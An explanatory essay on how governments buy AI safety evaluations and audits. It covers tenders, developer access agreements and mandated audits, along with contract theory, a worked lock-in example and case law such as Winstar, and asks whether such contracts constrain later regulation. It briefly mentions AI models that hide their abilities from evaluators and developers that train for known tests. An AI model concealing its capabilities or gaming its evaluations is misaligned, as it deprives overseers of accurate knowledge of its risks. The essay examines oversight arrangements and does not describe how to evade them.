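# Government contracts for AI safety evaluation and audit, and whether they constrain later regulation

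## What governments buy, from whom, and how a contract could limit regulation

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train nearly all of them. Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to run tests, called evaluations, of what these models can do, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or could break into a computer network unaided. An audit is broader than an evaluation. In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard.

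No government does all of its AI safety evaluation and audit by itself. Governments hire specialist testing organisations, sign agreements with developers, accept computing credits from them, or pass laws that make developers hire auditors. A later parliament or regulator inherits these arrangements, which may get in the way of stricter rules. It is hard to know how often that happens, because the field is only about three years old.

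These arrangements bind governments to very different degrees. A government can leave some of them immediately without penalty, while a promise to pay a supplier for years can outlast the ministers who made it. A contract can also make regulation easier, since a regulator that has never tested a model will struggle to write or enforce a sensible rule about testing.

### Why governments need outside help

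The usual explanation for these contracts is that governments lack the models, specialist staff and computing power. Whether they lack the staff and computing power varies a lot between governments.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot compel a developer to do anything, but it reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity.

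Its American counterpart is much smaller. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so an administration is fairly free to reshape it.

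Unlike the other two, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. *Article 92* of the Act lets the office evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said such access becomes mandatory from August 2026.

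Every government lacks the models themselves. Developers hold the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can test the public version of a model, but it refuses dangerous requests, so a tester learns whether the refusals hold and much less about what the model could do without them. For this reason developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. However large its budget, a government needs either the developer's consent or a law to get that kind of access.

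### Four ways to get a model tested

The practical differences between the arrangements depend on who controls the tester. The table shows the usual position, which the terms of a particular deal can change.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who instructs the tester | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contract with an outside evaluator | Government, usually by tender | Government | Government | Government, as far as the contract gives it the rights |
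| Access agreement with a developer | Government, which mostly uses its own staff | Usually no fee; each side bears its own costs | Government, within the access the developer grants | Government, subject to confidentiality terms |
| In-kind contribution from a developer | The public body that receives it | Developer, in credits, computing or staff time | The receiving body, within the giver's terms of use | The receiving body, subject to the same terms |
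| Audit required by a law or pledge | Developer, within any rules on independence | Developer | The law or pledge sets the subject; the developer signs the engagement | Developer, which may have to publish part |

The European Commission's AI Office invited bids for six lots of paid work in a tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk. The winners organise workshops to set risk thresholds, build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, and run more complex studies on demand. The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The AI Act was already in force when the Commission sought contractors, and the notice describes the work as support for enforcing it.

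Under an access agreement, the developer supplies the model and the government tests it. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Participation is voluntary, and NIST announced no penalty for leaving and no fee.

The EU can order developers to provide what a voluntary tester has to negotiate for. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission sets the technical means of access and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did, since a developer might otherwise learn the test and train for it.

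Developers also give goods instead of money. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, as CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reported in October 2026. Credits are prepaid use of the developer's own models. The recipient decides what to run, but it cannot spend the credits on salaries or a competitor's model. Credits worth £200 million at the developer's prices may also cost the developer a good deal less to provide. This gift supports work on detecting and countering pathogens, which is related to safety evaluation but distinct from it. Credits could also fund evaluation runs.

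Illinois was the first US state to make developers pay for audits. A large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That rule presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, so the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Law firms differ on what the developer must publish. Crowell & Moring mentions a "high-level summary" on the developer's website within 30 days, while Wilson Sonsini describes a redacted copy of the report,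 which the developer must also send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A pledge can create the same arrangement with weaker backing. In September 2026, AI leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House that include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Associated Press points out that the companies promoting outside evaluators can also limit those evaluators' access and do without their work.

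### What the government owes under each form of payment

How a paid contract would affect a later decision depends heavily on its payment terms. In a hypothetical case, a government expects to spend £10 million a year for five years on evaluations. After two years, the legislature decides that developers must hire licensed auditors instead, and the government no longer needs the service.

Under a fixed-price contract, the parties agree in advance on a sum for a defined piece of work, and the supplier bears the extra cost if the work takes longer than planned. A government that buys evaluations as a series of such jobs can stop by finishing or cancelling the current one and ordering no more. It then owes the price of that job or, if it cancels, whatever compensation the contract sets.

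A framework agreement fixes prices and terms with several suppliers, and the government then places orders, known as call-offs. If the framework sets no minimum, the government in the example owes nothing beyond the orders it has already placed. American agencies use two similar instruments, the blanket purchase agreement and the "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, though the second carries a minimum order. NAIAC (2023), the US government's advisory committee on AI, lists multi-supplier versions of both among the ways to break a large AI purchase into smaller tasks.

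A guaranteed minimum is a sum the government owes whether or not it uses the service. If the contract guarantees the full £10 million a year, the government still owes £30 million after the change of policy, for evaluations it no longer wants. If the contract guarantees half, it owes £15 million. Suppliers ask for such terms because they have to hire people and rent computers before the first order arrives.

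In an advance purchase commitment, the buyer promises to buy something that does not exist yet, provided that someone builds it to an agreed specification. Governments bought Covid-19 vaccines partly in this way. A state might similarly promise to buy a reliable test for whether an AI model hides its abilities from evaluators. The state would owe nothing if nobody managed to build the test, but it could owe the full price for a test that a new law had made redundant.

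### Four channels of constraint, and how to recognise them

An arrangement constrains regulation if it weakens, delays or prevents a rule that would otherwise have passed. When the cause is fear of claims or costs, this is usually called regulatory chill. It is hard to observe because officials who drop an idea early leave no failed bill behind. Governments also drop rules for many other reasons. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining, when he renamed CAISI in 2025, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". An administration with that outlook would have reason to avoid regulating even without a contract. A stalled rule is therefore weak evidence that an arrangement constrained regulation unless something links the two.

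Legal liability is the most concrete of the four channels. A new rule may make a contract impossible to perform, or worthless to the supplier, who then claims compensation. Evidence for this channel would be a claim, a threat of one, or legal advice that names the contract, followed by a change to the draft rule. Evidence against it would be a contract that let the government terminate for convenience on modest compensation, a change-in-law clause that put the cost on the supplier, or a rule that passed mid-contract and drew no claim. Liability requires an enforceable promise, so it arises mostly under paid contracts. A developer has little to sue over under an unpaid access agreement that either side can leave, and in a mandated audit the state need not be a party to the contract.

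Money already committed can influence a decision about a new rule even without a lawsuit. Strictly speaking, the £30 million in the example should not count against the new rule, because the government owes it either way. But the department still has to find new money for the replacement and explain to the public why it paid for evaluations that never took place. Budget papers or ministerial statements that cite the existing contract as a reason to wait would show that this is happening. A rule that starts the month the contract ends would be weaker evidence, since that may just be sensible planning. The effect is less likely if the contract guarantees no payment or the sum is small. The European tender averages about €1.5 million per lot, and it would be surprising if an amount like that delayed legislation for 27 countries.

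How much a government depends on a supplier is determined less by the size of the contract than by what the government could do without that supplier. There are few evaluators. SecureBio, a member of the consortium that won the European lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, had already won an award from CAISI for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). The consortium's leader, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is also a subcontractor on another lot of the same tender, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). In October 2025 the British government awarded a contract worth about £64,000 for a review of AISI's risk assessment methods after receiving a single bid. The explanation in its notice on Find a Tender, the national procurement site, is "absence of competition for technical reasons". Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Promoting Competition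 in Federal AI Procurement* (2024) warns that government AI contracts can entrench dominant companies, though it covers purchases of AI tools, not tests.

None of this shows that dependence has changed a rule. Evidence of that would be a government softening a measure after a supplier withdrew its services or threatened to. An evaluator has less reason to make such a threat than a developer does, since stricter rules usually mean more evaluation work. A developer's leverage comes from the access it grants. AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies build their models, and a British minister who wants a strict bill has to consider whether that access would continue. The best evidence against dependence would be an agency that can rerun last year's tests with its own staff, on a model whose developer objects. Owning the testing tools would help the agency run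 the tests itself, and a legal power like Article 92 would help it do so despite the developer's objection.

Political closeness is the hardest channel to demonstrate. Officials who share projects, announcements and career paths with developers may come to see regulation as the developers see it, or avoid embarrassing a partner. Britain has several examples of such ties. AISI's chief technology officer, who also advises the Prime Minister on AI, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Matt Clifford went from being the Prime Minister's AI adviser to head of international affairs at Anthropic (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The government announced AISI's present name together with a new Anthropic partnership (Computer Weekly, *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*). But much of the world's expertise in these models is in the companies that build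 them, so a competent testing office would probably hire from there whatever its politics. Some rules try to limit the problem directly. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must look at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

Evidence of closeness would include documents that link a dropped rule to a partnership, or a tester that publishes bad results about other companies' models but not its partners'. Critical findings about a partner, or a binding rule that the partner opposed, would be evidence against it. Silence is harder to interpret, as CAISI shows. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Deference to developers is one possible explanation, but OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.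 Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request may have come after the centre stopped publishing, so it does not settle the cause, but it makes political control at least as plausible an explanation as loyalty to the companies.

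## What economic theory predicts about long contracts for evaluation

Economists have studied long public contracts for prisons, water and cable television for decades. Their work is mainly relevant to two of the four channels, dependence on a supplier and money already committed. The older models don't include a legislature that might pass a stricter rule, but they are still useful because they cover a similar case, a government that changes its mind partway through a contract.

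### Work that a contract cannot fully describe

An incomplete contract leaves some situations or aspects of the work unspecified. Almost every contract for complicated work is incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Whoever holds the "residual control rights" makes the decisions the contract doesn't cover. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses this idea to model public services, with prisons as the main case.

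In the model, a government and a manager first agree on a basic service and a price. The manager then puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while effort i adds β(i) to quality, net of its cost. Both sides can see all of this, but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract can't reward or punish it. Finally, the two sides renegotiate and split any gains equally.

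A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving while the government bears the loss of quality, so it cuts until c′(e) = 1, the point at which another pound of effort saves only a pound. The social optimum also counts the marginal loss of quality, b′(e), so it comes earlier, where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. For a quality improvement, the contractor has to negotiate extra payment and gets only half the gain, so it improves the service less than is socially optimal.

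A public employee needs permission both to cut costs and to innovate. The two sides therefore weigh the harm from cost-cutting when they negotiate, but the employee gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government can replace the employee and keep the idea. In the model, public employees cut costs too little and, like contractors, innovate too little. The contractor is always cheaper, but its quality may be better or worse, depending on how much damage the cost-cutting does and how much innovation matters.

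Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should contract out refuse collection, where skimping does little harm. They say the same of weapons, because innovation matters a lot and the buyer can test the product against a specification. They lean against contracting out prisons. One of their examples is a New Jersey detention centre that had a riot in 1995. Its operator had hired former warehouse guards, which the contract turned out to allow.

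In an AI evaluation, the easiest thing to skimp on is elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do with better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that poor elicitation leads testers to underestimate models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which differences in elicitation on certain tasks mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. Even one setting can change a result. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a model given the same prompt scored 0.669 with a high reasoning budget and 0.546 with none. That wasn't a safety test, but a contractor paying for the computing would face the same choice.

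A tester who skimps will usually underestimate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, given enough effort, but never an upper bound. If a tester gets a model to break into a network, the buyer can check the demonstration. If the tester finds nothing, the model may be incapable or the tester may have stopped too early, and the buyer would get much the same report either way.

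The buyer can write staff hours, the number of attempts and the amount of computing into the contract, but skill and persistence are harder to specify. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that finding the upper limit of a model's capabilities may require a person to clear incidental obstacles, such as refusals and CAPTCHAs, which is impractical across hundreds of tasks. Prison contracts had a similar weakness. Many drew on the 463 standards of the American Correctional Association, which typically required a prison to have written rules without specifying their content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap in one developer's safety policy, which named several elicitation methods but omitted details such as how much computing to use for fine-tuning.

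Evaluation resembles weapons procurement in that somebody has to keep inventing new tests. But a buyer can check a missile by firing it at a target, whereas nobody knows an AI model's true limit to check an evaluation against. Hart and colleagues also assume that the harm from cost-cutting never exceeds the savings. The harm from missing a bioweapons capability could easily exceed them, which would make the case for public staff stronger than their theory implies. The scarcity of good evaluators also favors public staff, since an employee who is hard to replace can bargain for a larger share of the gains, at least if civil-service pay rules allow it. The theory suggests contracting out the building of new tests, which the buyer can inspect, and using public staff for the test runs on which a decision depends.

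This prediction is weaker for some suppliers because of two factors the model omits. Many evaluators are nonprofits, which cannot pay out savings to owners. An evaluator would also lose other clients if it reported nothing and a rival then found something serious.

In the paper's closest example to regulation, Hart and colleagues imagine that the US government has privatised the State Department under a contract that sets a policy towards each country. Russia then renounces communism, and the government has to persuade the contractor to change course. It would presumably pay more for this than it would pay a replaceable employee. Economists call this hold-up, where one side uses the other's dependence to get better terms. If a new law changed which dangers an evaluator must test for, the government would have to negotiate with the evaluator in the same way.

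The government could auction the contract for a high upfront price to offset the cost of later hold-ups, but Hart and colleagues point out that no bidder may be rich enough to pay it. A small research nonprofit surely would not be. Hart and colleagues also note that a lazy or corrupt official can write a bad contract, which then binds the government. On the other hand, their model allows that politicians who want to reward public-sector unions may keep too much work in-house.

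### How a competitive tender turns into dependence

Competition is the obvious remedy for hold-up. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that governments auction the right to run natural monopolies, services that only one company can sensibly provide. This is called franchise bidding. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace many of the central ideas of modern contract theory to the regulatory debates of that period. Williamson (1976) replied to Demsetz in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, which examined cable television and tried to separate the services for which markets work fairly well from those that need regulation.

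*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), explains how a buyer can come to depend on one supplier even if many companies competed for the contract. The winner makes investments that would lose much of their value with any other customer, and its staff learn things that outsiders don't know. By the time the buyer wants to change or renew the contract, it is dealing with one well-placed supplier and perhaps a few weak rivals. The supplier also depends on the buyer because of the investments it has made.

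Suppose an evaluator has worked for a government for two years. It has staff with security clearances, a secure laboratory, secret test questions, and results from earlier models to compare new results against. A rival can rent the same computers immediately, but it can't quickly reproduce these other assets. The government can partly choose how dependent it becomes on the evaluator. Williamson notes that a buyer can redesign a service to need fewer specialised investments, though the service will then perform somewhat worse. For example, a government could insist on widely used testing software and keep the secret questions itself.

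Quality may suffer as the end of the contract approaches. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) describes a hypothetical company with a 30-year contract to run a water system. If the company doubts the government will renew, it has little reason to maintain the pipes. If it is confident of renewal, it faces weaker competition and can let the service slip. For an evaluator, the equivalent of the pipes is its tests, which go out of date quickly as models improve. In either case, it could save money by reusing last year's tests.

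The same theory also provides the best argument for long contracts. An evaluator that builds a secure biology laboratory for one government is exposed to hold-up too, because the government could demand a lower price once the laboratory exists. A sensible evaluator would foresee this and build less or charge more. A guaranteed payment reduces that risk and should bring more investment, a lower price or both. Hart and colleagues assume that some investments require a long contract. Williamson expects long contracts backed by credible commitments to replace simple purchasing when both sides have specialised investments at stake. In the extreme case, he expects the buyer to do the work in-house.

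A guarantee makes sense for a laboratory that has only one possible customer, but much less for ordinary graphics processors or general-purpose engineers, because the evaluator could use them for another customer the following month. A supplier that asks for the same guarantee on all its costs is asking the government to insure it against ordinary business risk.

Another way to get good work without guaranteeing a long contract is to let the incumbent keep the job until a challenger beats it. *Contestable Licensing* models such a franchise and finds that the threat of a new auction can produce efficient outcomes even when the regulator can see quality but cannot prove it in court. In AI evaluation, quality is hard to see in the first place. A government would need to rerun some of the tests itself, or pay a second evaluator to do so, to tell whether an incumbent deserved to lose its contract.

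Studies in other industries broadly support this body of theory. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of it by 2006. Those tests mostly concern which arrangements organisations choose, so they are better evidence on whether dependence arises than on whether it delays a law.

### A worked example of a guaranteed contract

The following figures are invented. They describe a far larger contract than the European tender, so that the effect is easy to see.

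A state signs a five-year contract for evaluations at £40 million a year and guarantees 80% of the payments. After two years it considers replacing the contractor with a statutory inspectorate, a public body with legal powers to test models. The inspectorate would cost £30 million a year. Over the remaining three years, its work would be worth £50 million more to the public than the contractor's.

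If the state stays, it pays £40 million a year for three more years, a total of £120 million. If it switches, it owes the contractor 80% of that, £96 million, and pays £90 million for the inspectorate, a total of £186 million. The state stays because switching costs £66 million more and the benefit is only £50 million.

| Choice after year two | Paid to the contractor | Paid for the inspectorate | Total | Extra benefit | Net result compared with staying |
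|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | £120m | £0 | £120m | £0 | £0 |
| Switch, with 80% guaranteed | £96m | £90m | £186m | £50m | £16m worse |
| Switch, with a £20m break fee | £20m | £90m | £110m | £50m | £60m better |

The state owes the guaranteed £96 million either way, so it is choosing between paying another £24 million for three more years of the old service and £90 million for the inspectorate, which would be better. Without the guarantee, the inspectorate would also have been cheaper.

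If the contract had let the state leave for a fee of £20 million, switching would have cost £110 million, £10 million less than staying. The public would also have received the extra £50 million of benefit, so the state would have gained £60 million in total.

When the state signs the contract, it doesn't know whether it will want to switch. If it puts the chance at 40%, the guarantee has an expected cost of £24 million (40% of £60 million) compared with the version with a break fee. The supplier's discount for the guarantee has to exceed that amount, which is 12% of the £200 million price. If the chance were 10%, the discount would only have to exceed 3%. A guarantee is therefore a better bargain in a settled field than in one where the law is likely to change within two years. The ministers who sign may accept too small a discount, because they get it straight away while their successors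 may bear the cost.

The result is sensitive to the share that the state guarantees. If the state guaranteed less than two-thirds, it would owe less than £80 million on leaving and would choose the inspectorate. It could also switch if the inspectorate could use the evaluations already paid for. The state would break even if these saved the inspectorate just £16 million over three years. A contractor that can work under the new law is therefore much less of an obstacle than one whose work the law makes useless.

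The example also leaves out bargaining. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides renegotiate without cost and share the gains equally. If so, the guarantee wouldn't block the inspectorate, because the state would gain from any buyout below £80 million. If stopping work saved the contractor £100 million in costs, it would give up £20 million of profit, so any buyout between £20 million and £80 million would leave both sides better off. An equal split gives a buyout of £50 million. The state switches and gains £30 million, half of what it would have gained with the break fee, and the expected cost of the guarantee falls from £24 million to £12 million.

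Real negotiations may well go worse than this, because the state doesn't know the contractor's costs and the contractor may hold out for something near £80 million. A minister would also have to defend a large payment for work that nobody will do. But a guarantee can stop a worthwhile reform only if bargaining fails, so anyone who claims that a contract blocked a law should explain why the state couldn't pay the contractor to give up the guarantee.

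The inspectorate's figures may also be too optimistic, because the example assumes that it opens on time, within budget and fully staffed. Williamson criticises analysts who compare a flawed existing arrangement with a perfect alternative, and argues that they should count the cost of putting the alternative in place. If setting up the inspectorate cost more than £60 million, the state would be right to stay even with the break fee.

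### A 2026 model of lock-in and AI accountability

Burnat and Davidson (2026), two researchers at the University of Bath, apply some of these ideas to AI in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. They ask why companies can produce plenty of safety documents and standard test results while the harms continue. Their model concerns a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer, called the deployer, that uses it. Neither party is a government buying evaluations.

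The vendor moves first. It chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on mitigation, meaning work that actually reduces harm. The deployer adopts the system if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, then decides how closely to monitor it. Harm occurs with probability θ minus the mitigation, where θ is the initial risk. Evidence of the harm emerges with probability

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

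where t is auditability, m is monitoring, and α and β measure how much each contributes. The regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence.

Lock-in reduces how much of its loss a deployer can recover by using the evidence. A deployer that is free to leave can recover a share δ, for example by threatening to take its business elsewhere. A switching cost of s reduces that share to δ/(1 + s), so the deployer recovers half as much when s = 1 and a tenth as much when s = 9. Because evidence is then worth less, the deployer monitors less. The vendor therefore faces a smaller risk of penalties and spends less on mitigation. It also never exceeds the minimum standard of auditability, since that would cost money and make penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible standard but does less to prevent harm than would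 be best for society.

Independent audit works differently. The vendor's mitigation, up to the point where no risk is left, equals

(λF/k) × (H + Δ).

Here λF is the scale of penalties, k is the cost of mitigation, H is the vendor's exposure through auditability and monitoring, and Δ is the exposure that independent audits add. Because the switching cost affects H but not Δ, a strong enough independent audit brings mitigation up to the social optimum no matter how locked in the deployer is.

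Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with made-up values and an initial risk of 60%. With a switching cost of 9 and no independent audit, the risk of harm is 37%. Cutting the switching cost to 1 lowers it to 27%, and then adding an independent audit of strength 1 lowers it to zero. By the paper's formula, an audit strength of about 0.42 would eliminate the risk at any switching cost, so lock-in matters in this example only when independent audit is absent or weaker than that.

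The paper often applies to government contracts only by analogy. If the government takes the deployer's place, a state that relies on one supplier has less reason to check that supplier's work, because it could do little about a bad result. This is a plausible prediction about monitoring, but it doesn't extend to legislation, since the penalties, audit capacity and switching cost are fixed from outside the model. No one in the model decides whether to pass a law, so lock-in cannot influence that decision there.

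The analogy also casts doubt on the paper's most encouraging result, that strong audit can counter lock-in. Burnat and Davidson treat audit capacity as independent of lock-in, but a government that buys its evaluations from outside may be locked in to the organisation that supplies that capacity. Lock-in could then weaken the audit, which would no longer be a dependable remedy. The European AI Office's powers to evaluate models would help here only if the office had staff or alternative contractors able to use them.

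Burnat and Davidson acknowledge other limits. The model has a single vendor and a single round, so it leaves out competition between vendors and reputation built up over time. It assumes everyone knows the initial risk, which is generous for a frontier model. Its numbers are not estimates of real quantities. They also warn that an audit can become a formality, in which case it adds very little to Δ.

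Burnat and Davidson's proposals for measuring lock-in may prove more useful than the model's predictions. They suggest looking at tools and fine-tuned models that work with only one provider, the cost of moving data and retraining, and how often buyers switch or hold a new tender. This information could come from procurement records, migration projects and surveys. Researchers could test whether lock-in reduces monitoring by comparing deployers before and after a rule makes switching easier. Burnat and Davidson caution that sectors with more lock-in may also differ in risk and in how capable their institutions are, so a simple comparison between sectors would be misleading.

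For government evaluation contracts, a researcher could measure the number of bidders at each renewal, the share of tests that public staff can run alone, and the months a new supplier would need to reproduce the last set of results. The single bid for the British review of risk assessment methods would be a warning sign, though a weak one because the contract was so small. Renewal rates are harder to interpret, because a government that is happy with its evaluator will also keep renewing. Asking officials what they would do if the evaluator closed next month would probably be more informative.

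## What the law lets a government promise, and what breaking the promise costs

A supplier that objects to a new law can ask a court for money or for an order that the law doesn't apply to it. British and American courts hardly ever grant such an order. Whether they award money depends on what the state promised, and the sums have ranged from nothing to several hundred million dollars.

### British law and the power to change course

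No contract can stop the UK Parliament from legislating, because no parliament can bind a later one. Parliament can also cancel compensation that the government owes. In 1964 the House of Lords held that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed during the Second World War, and the next year Parliament abolished the claim retrospectively. Doing that would be harder today, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects property, which can include a claim for money.

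Ministers, regulators and other public bodies have only the powers the law gives them, and courts won't let them bargain those powers away. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion. In an early case, the trustees of Ayr harbour used a statutory power to buy some of a Mr Oswald's land compulsorily. ScotWays' *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* explains that they tried to reduce his compensation by promising not to use the land in a way that harmed what he had left. Buildings on the plot could have cut him off from the harbour, according to the case summary *Oswald v Ayr Harbour Trustees*. The House of Lords held in 1883 that the trustees couldn't make that promise, because Parliament had granted the power for the public's benefit.

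The leading case on central government concerned a Swedish ship, the Amphitrite. During the First World War, the British government assured the ship's owners that it could leave if it landed a cargo at a British port. Officials then refused to let it go, and the owners sued unsuccessfully. I-CONnect's *Fetters on Prerogative Powers* reports that Mr Justice Rowlatt found in 1921 that there was no valid contract. He accepted that the Crown can bind itself by a commercial contract, but held that it can't fetter its future executive action. *Constitutional Issues Affecting Public Private Partnerships* (2006) quotes his reasoning that such action must be "determined by the needs of the community when the question arises".

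That left open which promises count as commercial. In 1926 the House of Lords heard a case about an electricity company that had taken over a local authority's supply and promised not to charge more than the neighbouring borough, according to ICLR's *Birkdale District Electric Supply Company, Limited v Corporation of Southport* (1926). The company argued unsuccessfully that the promise unlawfully restricted its statutory power to set prices. It had that power for commercial purposes and had made the promise for commercial reasons, according to the summary in *Birkdale District Electric Supply Co. Ltd v The Corporation of Southport*. Lord Birkenhead still affirmed the general rule that a public body can't make a contract incompatible with the proper exercise of its powers. A 1987 decision about a London council's housing land, *Regina v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council, ex parte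 Beddowes*, added that a restriction on a power is lawful if the body can reasonably be seen as pursuing the purpose for which it holds that power.

A long contract for evaluations would usually pass this test, since a government that buys evaluations is using its powers. A clause in which a regulator agreed never to demand stricter evaluations would probably fail. The promise would then be void and the supplier could not claim damages, so it would have little reason to pay for such a clause.

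If a new Act makes the contracted work illegal, English law normally ends the contract without fault on either side, and the supplier gets damages only if the state had taken on that risk. In AI evaluation, a new Act is more likely to make the work pointless than illegal. The contract then continues, and the government has to pay for the tests or use whatever right it has to terminate.

### Three American doctrines

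American legislatures can bind their successors more than Parliament can. The Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and the federal government can create some contractual rights that a later Congress must honour. Courts have developed several doctrines to limit this power.

Under the reserved-powers doctrine, some government promises aren't binding. Mississippi granted a company a charter to run lotteries and outlawed lotteries a year later. In Stone v. Mississippi (1880), the Supreme Court held that a legislature can't bargain away its police power, the general power to protect public health, safety and morals.

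Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts read a contract as giving up a government's sovereign power only if the contract makes this unmistakably clear. For example, an Apache tribe that had leased land to oil companies could later tax their production because the leases didn't mention the power to tax.

The sovereign-acts doctrine protects the government from liability when a law or order that applies to everyone happens to disrupt one of its contracts. In Horowitz v. United States (1925), a merchant bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it within a certain time. The federal Railroad Administration then embargoed silk freight. The price of silk fell before the shipment arrived, and the merchant could not recover the loss from the government.

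### Winstar, step by step

The government relied on all of these doctrines before the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the closest thing in American law to a test case on whether a contract can make regulation expensive.

The case began with the savings and loan crisis. Hundreds of "thrifts", local lenders that specialised in mortgages, failed in the early 1980s because they earned low fixed rates on old loans and had to pay high rates to depositors. The federal agency that insured the deposits couldn't afford to close all the failing thrifts, so regulators encouraged healthier institutions and outside investors to take them over. More than 300 such mergers took place between 1980 and 1986.

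Since the regulators were short of cash, they offered buyers of failed thrifts favourable accounting. A buyer could record the gap between a thrift's debts and its assets as an asset called goodwill, count it towards the buyer's required capital, and write it off over up to 40 years. Glendale Federal, for example, had a net worth of $277 million in 1981 and took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, Glendale would immediately have been insolvent by about $460 million.

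In 1989 Congress decided that this kind of accounting had made the crisis worse. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3% of their assets and excluded goodwill from that capital, with a transition period that ended by 1995. Many thrifts immediately fell below the minimum. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three whose cases reached the Supreme Court. The third, Glendale, survived by raising private money.

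All three asked for damages rather than an exemption from the new law, and seven of the nine justices agreed that the government was liable. Justice Souter, writing for four of them, read the agreements as a kind of insurance, in which the regulators had promised to bear the loss if capital rules changed, not to keep the rules the same. He borrowed an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow takes the risk that it won't. On this reading Congress had given up no power, so the reserved-powers and unmistakability doctrines did not bar the claims. Justice Scalia and two others thought this distinction was artificial, because almost every contract makes a party liable if it doesn't perform. In their view the government had unmistakably promised to regulate the thrifts in a particular way.

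The sovereign-acts defence failed too. Three justices thought FIRREA targeted the government's own contracts too directly to count as a general law, since members of Congress had openly argued about whether they were breaking the deals. Souter also reasoned, joined by a fourth justice, that capital rules had changed often enough to make another change foreseeable, and that the agreements existed partly to settle who would pay for it.

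The contracts' wording mattered a lot. One thrift's agreement required it to comply with all applicable laws, and the government argued that this covered the new capital rules. Souter replied that the clause required the thrift to obey the law but did not excuse the government from paying. The government had won an earlier case in which the contract explicitly let it change its capital rules without owing the buyer anything.

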